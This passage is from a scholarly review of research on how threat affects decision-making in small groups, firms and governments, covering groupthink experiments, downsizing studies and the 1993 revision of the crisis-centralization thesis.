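In a dissertation on team stress, Ellis (2003) found that acute stress disrupted both how team members allocated information to teammates and how they retrieved it from them. Retrieval suffered less in teams whose members had shared more information beforehand.

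### Threat and groupthink

In the 1981 model, groupthink results partly from external threat, whereas Irving Janis had stressed cohesion. For years, experimenters had trouble producing bad decisions with either threat or cohesion. In *Threat, Cohesion, and Group Effectiveness* (1992), Turner, Pratkanis and colleagues counted six experiments that had varied several of Janis's conditions at once. None of the six had made decisions worse. Most of them introduced stress through a written case about someone else's crisis, so the participants had little to lose.

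Turner and colleagues threatened their participants' reputations. They gave 60 groups of three students a problem in which workers assembling car instrument panels are producing less because an ageing colleague, Joe, can't keep up. Coders scored each solution from 1 to 7. Hiring more staff earned a 1 because the case said none were available. Removing Joe, the answer groups tend to reach unless encouraged to look further, earned a 3. Rotating the workers every hour earned a 7.

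The experimenters told the high-threat groups that a camera was recording them and that corporate and campus training sessions would use the tapes of groups that worked badly. To create cohesion, they gave some groups a shared name and five minutes to list what the members had in common. Other groups had no name and listed their differences. The average scores were:

| | Low threat | High threat |
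|---|---|---|
| Low cohesion | 2.32 | 3.87 |
| High cohesion | 3.40 | 2.39 |

Threat improved the decisions of groups without a shared identity, perhaps because it made them try harder. In cohesive groups it seemed to worsen them, although the fall from 3.40 to 2.39 was not statistically significant by itself. The students' ratings of how threatened they felt did not match the conditions either.

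A later experiment in the same article, with 41 groups that were all cohesive, dealt with both weaknesses. The threatened students reported feeling more threatened, and their groups scored 2.17, compared with 3.66 for unthreatened groups. A third set of groups faced the same threat but heard background music that the experimenters had described as distracting and harmful to performance. These groups scored 3.68. In pretests, the music itself had made no difference, so having an excuse for poor performance apparently helped.

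Turner and colleagues concluded that groupthink is a way for members to protect a favourable image of their group. A group that fears looking incompetent may handicap itself so that it can blame the handicap if it fails, but a group that already has an excuse doesn't need to. If they are right, some standard remedies could backfire. A devil's advocate or an outside expert would help only if members felt that the group's image was safer as a result, and a chief executive who brings in consultants to find out what went wrong may make her managers more defensive.

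Threatened groups made these bad decisions without any sign of restricted information. They remembered as many facts from the case as other groups, listed as many alternatives and wanted as much additional information. In the later experiment they took longer, about 26 minutes against 20 for unthreatened groups. Members may not recall their own discussions accurately, but the 1981 model suggests there should have been at least some narrowing.

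Other research casts doubt on whether the damage depends on cohesion. *Perceived Threat, Cohesion, and Group Problem Solving in Intergroup Conflict* reports a conflict simulation in which groups competed over values and scarce resources. Problem-solving worsened in groups with large increases in perceived threat, whether their cohesion rose or stayed stable. It also worsened in groups with high and rising cohesion, however much their perceived threat increased. These are correlations between changes over time, so poor problem-solving might have made groups feel more threatened. The experiments by Turner and colleagues are better evidence about causation, but they cover only the threat of public embarrassment.

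The effect of threat on a team can also depend on how its members are divided. In *Fuse or fracture?* (2017), Spoelma and Ellis ran two experiments with 184 teams on faultlines, the lines along which a team may split into subgroups. When the subgroups differed in identity, threat made the division less harmful to creativity because members felt safer speaking up. The results only partly supported the prediction that, when subgroups held different information, threat would provoke conflict over status and so worsen decisions.

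Harrow's sales and plant managers differ mainly in what they know, so they would be in the second situation. A fight over status does not look much like constriction of control, in which influence moves smoothly to the people at the top. Lisanne van Bunderen's doctoral research, as summarized by Rotterdam School of Management, also found that threat may start power struggles in individualistic teams, and that removing the hierarchy is one way to prevent them. The 1981 model allows for some such disorder, but only in groups that blame themselves or expect to fail.

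### Leaders, experts and people outside the team

Most of these experiments allowed influence to shift only up the hierarchy, but a team may instead give more influence to whoever knows most. *The power dynamics of crisis decision-making teams* reports an experiment in which 40 teams, each with a leader, an expert and a third member who had no power, faced a crisis. Members were more likely to name the expert as the most influential person when the expert was competent, and the leader when the expert was incompetent. The teams tended to reach the correct choice in either case.

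This comparison shows that a team can still recognize expertise in a crisis, but not how much influence the expert would have had in calm conditions. The result also depends on members being able to tell a competent expert from an incompetent one. Harrow's managers might find that hard if the question is which plastics a carmaker will want in three years.

Leadership can also change hands several times within one emergency. Katherine Klein and colleagues (2006) studied hospital trauma teams, in which senior doctors handed the active lead to junior colleagues and took it back, sometimes repeatedly. The senior doctors kept their formal authority even while a junior colleague was leading. The same team could therefore look centralized or decentralized depending on when it was observed. Trauma teams do this work every day and have a clear ranking to fall back on, so a newly formed crisis team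 might not manage such handovers.

Laboratory teams also cannot consult anyone outside the room. Choi, Sung and Kim (2010), in *How Do Groups React to Unexpected Threats?*, asked 108 employees in 30 teams at five large Korean companies about a crisis their team had faced in the previous year. External factors had caused 90% of the crises, and how well the teams coped depended strongly on their dealings with people outside the team, such as senior managers, other departments and customers. The employees chose the crisis and rated their own success, so those who remembered doing well may also have remembered more contact with outsiders. Still, the result suggests that experiments on isolated teams miss one of the more important kinds of restriction, in which a team stops talking to outsiders.

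Experiments do not clearly show whether a leader in a crisis should take charge or invite participation. Uitdewilligen (2022), in *Participative or directive leadership behaviors for decision making in crisis management teams*, found little theory or evidence on the relative benefits of the two styles. A partial answer comes from two groupthink experiments described by Turner and colleagues, in which Flowers (1977) and Leana (1985) told some leaders to be directive and others to be participative. Groups with directive leaders proposed fewer solutions in both studies, and in Flowers's they also shared less information. Constriction of control can therefore cause restriction of information, whether or not anybody feels threatened. Neither study showed whether directive leaders would have done better with only minutes to decide.

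More recent research mostly compares teams that are all under threat. *Team Decision-Making in Crisis* (2023) used a survival simulation to study how emotional differences between members, and the team's norms for working together, affected its decisions. Such work may help in choosing or preparing a team, but it can't show how threat affects influence because it has no unthreatened teams for comparison.

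### Preparation

Kamphuis then tested whether training could protect teams from the effects of threat. 174 officer cadets from the Netherlands Defence Academy, in 58 teams, planned the same kind of evacuation. Some teams first had training that clarified each member's position and guided them through a discussion of how to combine what they knew. This was meant to strengthen the team's transactive memory, its members' shared awareness of who knows what. Threat damaged transactive memory, coordination and members' monitoring of one another's performance in untrained teams but not in trained ones.

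This makes it less likely that rigidity is an automatic result of fear, since the trained cadets faced the same threat. But the benefits Kamphuis reported were in coordination, and he did not report that training stopped leaders from tightening control. He also worried about teams that normally spread authority widely. If such a team suddenly centralizes under threat, decisions go to a leader who has never had to know the details, and the team may end up worse off than one that was centralized from the start.

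Training only the junior members may not be enough. Driskell and Salas described an experiment by Katz (1970) in which assertiveness training made lower-status people participate somewhat more, but their higher-status partners reacted with considerable hostility. Driskell and Salas recommended changing what both sides expect of each other, as crew training in aviation tries to do.

Research on companies in wartime suggests a conclusion similar to that of the cadet experiment. Jönköping University's *Why some leadership teams act in crisis* (2026) compares leadership teams in Ukraine and Israel. Many of the Ukrainian teams were unprepared for the escalation of February 2022 and struggled to act at first, though they adapted over time. Teams in Israeli companies owned by kibbutzim (collective communities) coordinated and decided rapidly under conditions at least as extreme. Jönköping University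 attributes the difference mainly to earlier training and simulation. But the comparison was not randomized, and kibbutz-owned companies differ from Ukrainian ones in much more than training.

### Which parts of the model hold in small groups

The claim that threat restricts information has the best support, but mainly in teams where each member holds a different part of the answer. Kamphuis's teams had to find information and pass it on, and threat made them worse at both. The students who discussed Joe had all read the same case, and threat did not reduce what they took in. Threat seems to impair the exchange of information between people more than each person's ability to absorb it, and Ellis's results are consistent with this.

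The evidence on constriction of control differs for subordinates and leaders. Subordinates seem to defer more under stress, both in laboratory pairs and in larger groups. Leaders became more controlling in the evacuation teams, easier to persuade in the checkerboard experiment and more inclined to consult in Torrance's military teams. A reasonable guess is that leaders tighten control when they think they don't have time to listen, and keep listening when it takes little time. If so, much of the danger comes from subordinates who stop volunteering what they know, and a leader could reduce it by asking them.

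The well-learned response, the part of the model that matters most to a firm like Harrow, has hardly been tested in groups. The problem about Joe comes closest, because it has an obvious answer that scores 3. Threatened cohesive groups averaged 2.39 and 2.17, so at least some of them did worse than the obvious answer, which the model doesn't quite predict. But removing Joe was only the first idea that came to mind, and the groups had never practised it. In a proper test, researchers would train teams in a routine until it worked smoothly, threaten half the teams, and then change the problem so that the routine failed, as Luchins did with individuals in his water-jar problems.

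## Tests in firms, schools and public agencies since 1987

The main difficulty in field research on threat-rigidity is telling a reaction to threat apart from a practical adjustment. Unlike laboratory experimenters, who decide whom to threaten, field researchers have to find organizations that are already in trouble, and trouble changes more than how people feel. A college that loses a tenth of its income, for example, has to close something, and somebody above the departments has to choose what. Its president may therefore take over spending decisions without feeling threatened.

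### Colleges, clinics and schools

Kim Cameron, David Whetten and Myung Kim published two articles in 1987 on US colleges in decline. They defined decline as a substantial fall in resources over a given period and distinguished it from turbulence, in which resources change rapidly and irregularly. A college whose income falls by 3% every year is declining, but it can plan ahead. If income rises by 10% one year and falls by 9% the next, the college ends up with almost the same income as it started with, but it can't predict how many teachers it can afford. The researchers associated decline with more centralization and conflict, lower morale and less innovation.

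The centralization and the loss of innovation fit threat-rigidity. The conflict fits Hermann's crisis model better than the idea that threatened groups become more united. But John Freeman and Michael Hannan had already suggested a political reason why the centre might gain from cuts. Administrators usually decide where cuts fall, and they can resist or delay cuts to their own offices. The balance then shifts towards the centre even if nobody is under stress.

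Cameron and Smart (1997) later examined whether colleges' reaction to decline does more damage than the decline itself. For *Maintaining Effectiveness Amid Downsizing and Decline in Institutions of Higher Education*, they surveyed 927 trustees, 1,321 administrators and 1,158 department heads at 334 four-year colleges. They measured nine dimensions of effectiveness and looked for 12 dysfunctional attributes associated with downsizing. Colleges in financial decline were less effective when these attributes emerged but could remain effective without them.

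This is only weak evidence that rigid reactions harm organizations. A college may develop internal dysfunctions because it is failing, and department heads who dislike their president are likely to report both more dysfunction and less effectiveness.

Losing money and losing staff may also have different effects. *Decreasing Organizational Size*, a theoretical article by Robert Sutton and Thomas D'Aunno, proposes that losing money makes organizations more "mechanistic", which roughly means more centralized and more bound by rules. It proposes that staff cuts are also threatening and have the same effect at first, but that the effect later reverses as the threat fades, because an organization with fewer people generally needs less formal structure. If a company laid off a third of its workers, a researcher might find tighter control after two months but looser control after two years.

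D'Aunno and Sutton (1992) studied drug-treatment organizations that were losing funds. Such organizations are useful for testing the theory because many depend on public money, and a budget cut can hit a well-run clinic as hard as a badly run one. A firm's income, by contrast, often falls because of something the firm did.

Alan Daly, and separately Brad Olsen and Dena Sexton, applied threat-rigidity in 2009 to schools under accountability pressure. Under No Child Left Behind, the US federal law of 2002, schools that repeatedly missed their test-score targets faced sanctions that could include a new curriculum or the replacement of staff. The law therefore both threatened these schools and took some decisions away from them, so a comparison of failing and passing schools could find less teacher control in the failing ones even if the threat had not changed how their principals behaved. A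 better test would look at decisions that the law did not cover, such as who sets the agenda for staff meetings.

### Before, during and after a downsizing

Measurements taken before a threat are rare, because few researchers can predict which organizations will face one. Amabile and Conti (1999), in *Changes in the Work Environment for Creativity During Downsizing*, had some by chance. In January 1993, for an earlier study, they had surveyed 455 employees of an electronics company with more than 30,000 staff. About four months later, the company's chairman announced that it would cut 12–15% of its workforce. Amabile and Conti surveyed 102 employees in July 1994, when the company had made about 60% of the planned cuts, another 87 that December, as the cuts were ending, and 110 more in May 1995.

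Employees rated statements about their work from 1 (never or almost never true) to 4 (always or almost always true). The averages were:

| | Jan 1993 | July 1994 | Dec 1994 | May 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity of the work | 2.73 | 2.35 | 2.49 | 2.54 |
| Freedom in one's own work | 2.93 | 2.76 | 2.80 | 2.97 |
| Sufficient resources | 2.78 | 2.58 | 2.68 | 2.89 |
| Encouragement from the organization | 2.58 | 2.24 | 2.35 | 2.47 |
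| Support within the work group | 3.07 | 2.71 | 2.95 | 2.92 |
| Organizational impediments | 2.25 | 2.44 | 2.27 | 2.18 |

Amabile and Conti suggested how the survey might reflect the mechanisms of threat-rigidity, though they did not test those mechanisms. Centralization should reduce freedom, and cost-cutting should reduce resources. Restricted information should reduce encouragement and support, while reliance on routine should add to impediments such as risk avoidance and attachment to the status quo. All of these survey measures had changed in the predicted direction by July 1994.

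Freedom, however, fell by only 0.17, about half as much as encouragement and support. The evidence for worse communication is therefore stronger than for lost control. Freedom is also a poor measure of centralization. An engineer who has taken on a dismissed colleague's work may feel less free even though nobody has taken decisions away from her. By May 1995 freedom had returned to its original level, but creativity had not.

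In the three later rounds, employees also estimated how much their department had already shrunk and how much it would shrink in the next year, so the survey can separate the threat of cuts from the cuts themselves. Those who expected more cuts reported less creative work, as did those whose work groups had been broken up. Past cuts made no significant difference. This fits threat-rigidity theory, which is about threat rather than loss. But the three measures together explained only 4% of the variation in creativity, and people in a failing department have good reason to expect further cuts.

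One employee described how the threat worked: "They don't take risks because of the ramifications." Amabile and Conti found that the effect of expected cuts and broken-up groups on creativity disappeared once they took the work environment into account, which suggests that downsizing reduces creativity by making the work environment worse. But the same employees gave these ratings on the same questionnaire, so a general bad mood would also link their answers.

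The company's own records are less likely to be affected by mood. Between the year the downsizing started and the year it ended, employment fell by 15% and the number of inventions staff disclosed to the company fell by 24%, which is about 11% fewer inventions per employee. Patent applications fell by only 12%, but Amabile and Conti expected patents to react slowly.

Even a fall in inventions per person does not show that anyone became less inventive, because the company may have lost a larger share of its inventive people than of the others. Suppose that 20 of 100 employees each disclose three inventions a year and the other 80 disclose one each, for a total of 140, or 1.4 per person. If ten of the inventive 20 and five of the others leave, the remaining 85 disclose 105, or about 1.24 each. That is a 12% fall, although nobody who stayed has changed. Because the company required anonymous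 surveys, Amabile and Conti could not follow the same people over time, and they named changes in who remained as one possible explanation.

### Which employees threatened managers prefer

If threatened managers prefer familiar responses, they may think less of employees who suggest unfamiliar ones. *Creativity During Threat to Organizational Survival* (Halinski, Boekhorst and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes incremental creativity, which adapts existing products or practices, from radical creativity, which departs from them. At Harrow, an engineer who uses 3% less plastic in each dashboard shows incremental creativity, while one who wants to replace the moulding machines with equipment for recycled material shows the radical kind.

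Their first study took place at a North American technology company whose new flagship product sold badly. Of 389 employees, 186 rated their own creativity. About two months later, managers rated each employee's performance as low, medium or high. Roughly two months after that, the company laid off about a third of its workforce. Employees who reported more incremental creativity received somewhat better ratings, and those who reported more radical creativity received somewhat worse ones (standardized coefficients of .23 and −.22). Employees with better ratings were more likely to keep their jobs.

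Halinski and colleagues infer from this that radical ideas indirectly made people more likely to lose their jobs. But radical creativity alone was almost uncorrelated with surviving the layoff (−.01), so there is no clear sign that the company purged its radical thinkers. Everyone in the study also worked for the same threatened company, so the results don't show whether its managers would have given different ratings in a good year.

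Two experiments provided the missing comparison. The researchers recruited people who supervised employees, 410 for the first experiment and 565 for the second, and asked them to imagine managing someone at a fast-growing technology company. In the first experiment, the company's own flagship product succeeded or failed. In the second, a competitor's product did. Some participants read about an employee who followed procedures and others about one who kept proposing radical ideas. They rated the employee's performance from 1 to 5:

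| | Follows procedures | Proposes radical ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Own product succeeds | 4.17 | 4.19 |
| Own product fails | 3.64 | 3.31 |
| Competitor's product fails | 4.05 | 3.95 |
| Competitor's product succeeds | 3.88 | 3.67 |

Threat increased the penalty for radical ideas by 0.35 points in the first experiment (p = .032) and 0.11 in the second (p = .044), both narrowly significant. Threat also lowered the rating of the employee who followed procedures, by 0.53 points when the company's own product failed. The managers apparently rated everyone lower under threat, and lowered the radical employee's rating slightly more.

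Incremental ideas brought no reliable advantage in either experiment, contrary to the field study. Halinski and colleagues then looked for managers who did reward incremental ideas under threat, and found a possible effect among those who personally cared little for creativity. Because they looked only after the main prediction had failed, and the evidence was borderline, this is a hypothesis that needs independent testing.

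The two experiments also bear on the prediction by Staw and colleagues that groups unite against an external threat but loosen control if they blame themselves. A competitor's success is an external threat, while a failed product is the company's own failure. The penalty for radical ideas was larger after the company's own failure, but this is only weak evidence against the prediction, which concerns control within groups rather than performance ratings. The first scenario was also more threatening, raising participants' rating of the danger to the company by 1.94 points on a five-point scale, compared with 1.34 for the second.

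The managers in these experiments were paid £1 to read a short scenario, and their jobs were not at stake. Still, the experiments suggest how a threatened organization could lose information without anyone deciding to restrict it. If employees learn that unfamiliar proposals lower their ratings, they may stop offering such proposals.

### Researchers who might leave for a rival

To separate the threat of losing knowledge from an actual loss, Asija and Ringov used a change in the law that made a loss more likely without directly causing one.

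Where courts accept the inevitable disclosure doctrine, a judge can temporarily stop a departing employee who knows trade secrets from joining a competitor, based on a prediction that the employee will misuse those secrets there (JD Supra, *Inevitable Disclosure of Trade Secrets Doctrine Still Disfavored In New York*). Dogan and Slater (2023), in *The Long Shadow Of Inevitable Disclosure*, regard the doctrine as a serious restriction on changing jobs that has attracted less attention than non-compete clauses.

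When a state rejects the doctrine, firms there lose one way of keeping their researchers from joining rivals, so the risk of losing them rises before anyone has left. Fourteen US states rejected it in different years. Asija and Ringov followed publicly listed US manufacturers from 1991 to 2015 and used difference-in-differences, which compares how much firms changed when their state rejected the doctrine with how much other firms changed over the same period.

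In an invented example, firms in one state change their research budgets by an average of 12% a year before the ruling and 9% afterwards, while the average elsewhere falls from 12% to 11%. The estimated effect of the ruling is a reduction of two percentage points, because one point of the three-point drop would probably have happened anyway. The staggered dates help isolate this effect because a recession or a new technology is unlikely to reach each state just as its courts change their position.

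Asija and Ringov found that the threat made firms' research and development less dynamic. The reduction was greater for firms that faced more product-market competition. It was smaller for firms with financial slack and for firms with high absorptive capacity, the ability to recognize and use outside knowledge.

This is the strongest evidence so far that a threat causes rigidity in real firms, since managers did not choose when the law would change. It is weaker evidence about why the firms became rigid, because a firm that fears losing its researchers may sensibly avoid an ambitious project that a rival could soon copy. That would reduce dynamism without any narrowing of attention. The differences between firms also fit this explanation, since a firm with many competitors has more to lose from starting the project, and one with spare cash can pay its researchers enough to stay.

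The legal change also affects the researchers. Some will leave, so their firms are reacting to a loss as well as a threat, and others may choose different projects to impress outside employers. Comparing only firms that lost no researchers would come closer to isolating the effect of the threat, although those firms may be unusual in other ways.

### Rigidity as a cause, and organizations that disappear

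An organization may be in trouble because it was already rigid. According to later press reports, managers at the company Halinski and colleagues studied had warned internally that the flagship product had problems. If leaders ignored those warnings, the company was restricting information before the threat arose, and this helped to create the threat. A researcher who arrived after the product failed would find a threatened, poorly informed company and might wrongly conclude that the threat had restricted the flow of information.

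Muurlink, Wilkinson and colleagues, in *Managerial autism*, studied five young Australian firms that were growing rapidly around the time of the global financial crisis. They concluded that rigidity can cause a crisis as well as result from one, because managing employees' performance rigidly was likely to create more stress. A study of five firms without a comparison group cannot show how common this is, but the process is easy to imagine at Harrow. The chief executive cuts the plant managers' spending limit, one of them resigns, deliveries slip and the carmaker becomes more determined to leave.

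Researchers can reduce this problem by measuring rigidity before the threat begins, as Aghion, Bloom and colleagues did with delegation before the 2008 recession. Studying threats that come from outside the organization, such as court rulings, also helps.

Another problem is that organizations that fail usually drop out of the data. *Program Closure and Change Among VA Substance Abuse Treatment Programs* reports that the US Department of Veterans Affairs had 273 substance abuse treatment programmes in 1990, and only 223 of them were still in its records in 1994. A researcher who surveyed existing programmes in 1994 and asked about the past four years would miss the other 50.

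If 40% of the 223 surviving programmes had become more centralized, that would be about 89 programmes. The figure for the original 273 could then be from 33%, if none of the missing 50 had centralized, to 51%, if all of them had. The survivors would look more flexible than the whole group if centralizing makes closure more likely, and more rigid if it helps programmes survive.

Furr and Snow's *Threat Rigidity or Threat Action* covers every firm in the carburetor industry over twenty years, including those that failed, and its results count against threat-rigidity. Faced with a new technology, the firms innovated, moved resources and recombined what they knew. Their performance improved in a burst that Furr and Snow call a last gasp, which can give a firm false hope or even defeat the new technology.

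Whether this refutes the theory depends on what counts as a well-learned response. A firm that responds to a rival technology by making a much better carburetor is innovating, but it is also doing what it has always done. A researcher who counted new products would call the firm flexible, while one who studied its investment choices might call it rigid.

### What the tests leave out

Most field studies measure the threat and the well-learned response, the first and last steps in the 1981 model, but not the changes in information and control that are supposed to connect them. Researchers find an organization in difficulty, observe that it changed less than others or in a familiar way, and infer that its managers consulted fewer people and took control. In their review, DeBode and colleagues criticize the literature for lacking "fidelity to the theory's assumptions and core arguments", and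 this inference is an example of that problem.

Many other things can stop a threatened firm from changing. A bank may refuse to lend, the best engineers may have left, or waiting may be the right decision. Asija and Ringov's hypotheses concern how much research and development changed, not how many people managers consulted or who approved projects, so their results mainly support the theory's last step. Amabile and Conti came closer to testing the theory's middle steps, but through employees' feelings about their work.

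Researchers often infer threat too. Those who study risk-taking after poor results, for example, treat the results as the threat. Halinski and colleagues, however, checked that their scenarios felt threatening. *Organizational Actions in Response to Threats and Opportunities* went further by separating the dimensions of threat that matter in threat-rigidity from those that matter in prospect theory. Without this distinction, two studies of "threat" may be testing different theories. The paper found that threats had the predicted effects on organizations' actions, but opportunities did not.

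A survey scale for threat-rigidity, such as the one by Slyngstad and colleagues, could help researchers measure the middle of the sequence directly. They would still have to survey employees both before and after a threat, because employees who know their firm is in trouble may remember earlier years as more open than they were.

A proper test would follow the steps in order. At Harrow, a researcher could use meeting records and e-mails to count how many people the chief executive consulted each month, starting well before the carmaker's letter. Approval records would show who signed off on spending, and interviews in April would show whom the managers blamed. If the chief executive offered the discount first and stopped inviting the plant managers afterwards, the firm would have ended up as the theory predicts, but for a different reason.

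## The crisis-centralization thesis in government and its revision in 1993

Unlike most studies of threatened firms, studies of governments in crisis often record who took part in a decision, because inquiries and historians reconstruct the meetings afterwards. For decades, these studies seemed to show that decisions move to the top in a crisis. In *Crisis Decision Making* (1993), an article Boin later reprinted, 't Hart and colleagues argued that this crisis-centralization thesis describes only one of several ways governments respond.

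### Reasons to expect centralization

A ministry normally divides a problem among specialists and sends papers up through several layers for approval. This is slow and works best when problems are predictable. Crises are urgent and uncertain, so officials have to set normal procedure aside, and the obvious way to do that is to leave the decision to a few people at the top.

't Hart and colleagues found three different claims behind the thesis. One is that a small group of leaders and close advisers takes over from the wider bureaucracy. Glenn Paige reported this in his study of the American decision to fight in Korea, and Ole Holsti reported it in his study of the approach to the First World War. Many analysts of international crises later made the same claim.

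Another claim is that central government takes over from regions and cities. Regions and cities often welcome its money and staff, but political interference tends to come with them. In a study of Dutch crises, Rosenthal found that this could upset relations between levels of government long after the crisis ended.

Many constitutions give the executive special powers in an emergency, and the usual doctrine is that parliament should limit its role until the danger passes. Defenders of this doctrine accept some risk of despotism because they think a government that cannot act is more dangerous.

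The police, fire brigades and armed forces are organized around the same idea. In a large police operation, orders usually come down through a strict hierarchy, and junior officers learn only what they need for their own task.

Much of the evidence for the thesis came from international confrontations, especially those involving American presidents. These cases are a poor test of whether crises centralize decisions, because a president already has authority over war and diplomacy. That a president and a dozen advisers were in charge during the Cuban missile crisis is therefore not evidence that the crisis centralized authority. In floods and riots, where mayors, police forces and hospitals have powers of their own, centralization is less consistent.

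### What happens instead

Researchers who look only at leaders can miss important decisions made elsewhere. When the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise capsized off Zeebrugge in Belgium in 1987, the master of the largest ship on the scene coordinated the rescue at sea and defied the government's attempts to do so. Politicians and senior officials hurriedly set up a policy centre, but they had little left to do except follow the news, handle the press and control the volunteers arriving in the town. 't Hart and colleagues therefore suggest classifying decisions by how much they shape events, whatever the rank of the person who makes them.

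The 1993 revision of the thesis describes seven alternatives to centralization. One is informal decentralization, in which authority moves down without any change in the rules. When an explosion damaged the Apollo 13 spacecraft in 1970, the astronauts felt the jolt and grasped the danger sooner than the flight managers on the ground, who still hoped to land on the moon. NASA normally controlled flights tightly from the ground, but the managers and astronauts now worked out together how to bring the ship home.

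In the early 1980s, the Netherlands had 148 local police forces, most of them small or medium-sized. A force facing a riot was supposed to send a request for reinforcements through the mayor to the provincial governor, then wait for a decision that required consulting the Home Office. Commanders instead called for help through their own channels and got permission later. A researcher who relied on the official approvals would wrongly conclude that the decision had come from above.

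Another example, the Yom Kippur War of 1973, is less convincing because authority moved only from one person at the top to another. President Nixon was preoccupied with the Watergate scandal and left much of the crisis to Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser.

Formal decentralization is a decision, made in advance, to give lower levels more authority. For example, American strategists feared that a Soviet nuclear strike on Washington could kill everyone entitled to order a response, so presidents since Eisenhower had authorized some military commanders to launch a counterattack if such a strike disabled the capital. This reduced one danger of centralization but increased the number of people who could start a nuclear exchange by mistake.

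Non-decision covers several kinds of inaction, and the Heizel Stadium disaster in Brussels provides an example of each. Before the European Cup final in May 1985, Liverpool supporters attacked Italian fans, and the resulting panic and crush killed 39 people. The authorities let the match go ahead so that police reinforcements would have time to arrive, but they never considered stopping the television broadcast. The interior minister deliberately left the decision about the match to officials at the stadium. The public prosecutor and the justice minister considered making arrests on the spot but decided against it because there were too few police and the crowd was aggressive.

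Inaction can also be a reasoned policy. Early in the Cuban missile crisis, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara argued that it made little difference whether a Soviet missile came from Moscow or from Cuba. If he had persuaded the others, the government might not have treated the missiles as a crisis that called for centralized decisions.

Paralysis differs from non-decision in that the people responsible are unable to act. When angry construction workers attacked a newspaper in Amsterdam in 1966, its editor sent Mayor Van Hall increasingly urgent calls for help. The mayor neither responded nor told the advisers in the room with him about the calls. The workers had already left for lunch by the time someone intervened.

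An organization's structure can have the same effect. As the violence at Heizel escalated over 25 minutes, members of the Gendarmerie, Belgium's national police, could see that the situation was becoming serious. But their instructions were vague, they could not reach their commander, and the chain of command did not allow them to contact anyone above him.

In situational dominance, by contrast, people on the spot act because they cannot wait. East German border guards opened the Berlin Wall in 1989 under pressure from a crowd. Operators also improvised during the accidents at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the Bhopal chemical plant, but they did not contain either one.

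Leaders may also insist that a crisis is somebody else's responsibility, which 't Hart and colleagues call strategic evasion. They cite the British miners' strike of 1984–85, when the Thatcher government treated an industrial dispute as a law-and-order matter for the police. The seventh alternative, bureau-politics, is rivalry and bargaining between agencies.

### When each pattern should appear

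't Hart and colleagues turned these alternatives into eight hypotheses. The predicted response depends on how much time people think they have, whether they are at the top or in the field, and whether the organization was hierarchical or flexible before the crisis.

| Time pressure | Organization before the crisis | Response at the top | Response in the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Hierarchical | More centralization | Paralysis |
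| High | Flexible | Informal decentralization or strategic evasion | Situational dominance |
| Low | Hierarchical | Centralization and bureau-politics | Planned implementation and bureau-politics |
| Low | Flexible | Formal decentralization and bureau-politics | Varied implementation and bureau-politics |

The thesis still stands here, but only as a prediction about hierarchical organizations. These include much of government, such as most police forces and armies. The combination in the first row is the most worrying because leaders take over more decisions while people in the field wait for orders.

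The article draws these hypotheses from cases but does not test them or estimate how common each pattern is. The categories also overlap. Heizel is an example of both non-decision and paralysis, and the miners' strike is used as an example of both strategic evasion and centralized emergency rule. Both descriptions of the strike could be right, since a government can tighten its control of the police while denying responsibility for the dispute. Because a government's response may contain several patterns at once, a useful test would have to follow particular decisions over time.

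### Why agencies go on competing

In *The Bureau-Politics of Crisis Management* (1991), Rosenthal, 't Hart and Kouzmin argued that a crisis often makes rivalries between agencies worse. Many agencies with different interests take part and none can dictate to the others, so they agree on a compromise that may be hard to carry out.

Agencies have selfish reasons to compete. An emergency service that looks useless in an emergency may not survive, so it wants a visible role. When the United States planned to rescue its hostages in Iran in 1980, all four armed services demanded a part, and Marine pilots ended up flying unfamiliar Navy helicopters. Agencies also think about their future budgets. Good performance can earn them more money, but failure can also; the Belgian Gendarmerie used its failure at Heizel to win a larger budget.

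Unselfish agencies can clash too, particularly if they have never worked together. After an earthquake hit San Salvador in 1986, rescue teams from 14 countries concentrated on one collapsed building with nearly 300 people trapped inside. The Guatemalans arrived first and dug mainly with shovels and their bare hands. An American team with search dogs and advanced equipment then brought out 32 people alive in two and a half days. A Swiss team took over and worked in a different way. Each team was sure its own method was right, and the arguments grew until all work stopped on the fourth day and the interior minister had to step in.

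Competition can also improve a decision. In 1977, activists seeking independence for the South Moluccas, part of Indonesia, held hostages on a Dutch train and in a primary school. Local officials thought that the ministers in The Hague were too far away to understand the situation, and the ministers worried that the local officials were too involved. The two groups drew different conclusions from the same information and had to argue over the advantages and disadvantages of each option before the ministers ordered military action. They had more than two weeks to do this.

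The Iran mission lacked that kind of argument. The CIA director had an estimate that the mission was unlikely to succeed, but he did not mention it at the final meetings because he did not want to spoil the mood for action. Four services had fought over who would take part, but that dispute did not expose the plan's weakness. Bureau-politics seems to help only when agencies disagree about what to do.

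The 1993 hypotheses predict that agencies will put aside their rivalry if they have only minutes or hours to respond. Heizel is a counterexample. While people were dying in the stadium, commanders of the Gendarmerie and the emergency services argued over whose reinforcements should enter first, and the Gendarmerie refused to share information. But these agencies had already been rivals for months, and had even split the stadium diagonally so that two police forces could each control half. Urgency may keep agencies from starting new quarrels but not resolve the ones they already have.

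Donald Hafner objected in 1977 that the whole approach relies on an idea of organizational interest that is too broad to refute. It can explain an agency's demand for a role as protecting its interests and its refusal of one as avoiding blame. Researchers can reduce this problem by writing down what each agency stands to gain before they look at what it did.

### Coordination without command

Disaster researchers went further and questioned whether anyone should be in command. In *Disaster Crisis Management* (1988), Quarantelli summarized decades of fieldwork on floods, explosions and similar emergencies and found that established organizations keep their chain of command in a disaster. But when middle- and lower-level staff cannot reach their superiors, they make decisions they would not normally make, even in rigid bureaucracies.

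Agencies argue over work that normally belongs to nobody, such as mass burials or a large search for survivors, and over work that outsiders also want to do, such as guarding the disaster area, but seldom over familiar tasks such as putting out fires. Naming a commander would not necessarily settle these disputes, because agencies mean different things when they agree to "coordinate". Some think it means telling other agencies their plans, while others think it means letting one agency decide. Quarantelli recommended loosening the command structure at the height of an emergency, with officials "asking more than telling, requesting rather than ordering".

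Dynes and Aguirre (1979) had already offered an explanation in *Organizational Adaptation to Crises*. An organization can coordinate by plan, using schedules, rules and penalties for departing from them, or by feedback, in which people continually share information and adjust to one another. Feedback becomes more useful as tasks become less certain and the people doing them more varied. Large differences in rank discourage it, because people communicate less across them. A disaster makes tasks uncertain, brings in volunteers and specialists, and narrows differences in status, all of which favour feedback.

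A plan that sends every ambulance to the nearest hospital works for a road accident. After an earthquake, that hospital may be full within the hour. Somebody has to tell the drivers, who then tell the dispatchers which roads are blocked, so radio traffic rises sharply. Dynes and Aguirre noted that reviewers tend to treat such a rise as a failure of coordination, though it may make coordination possible.

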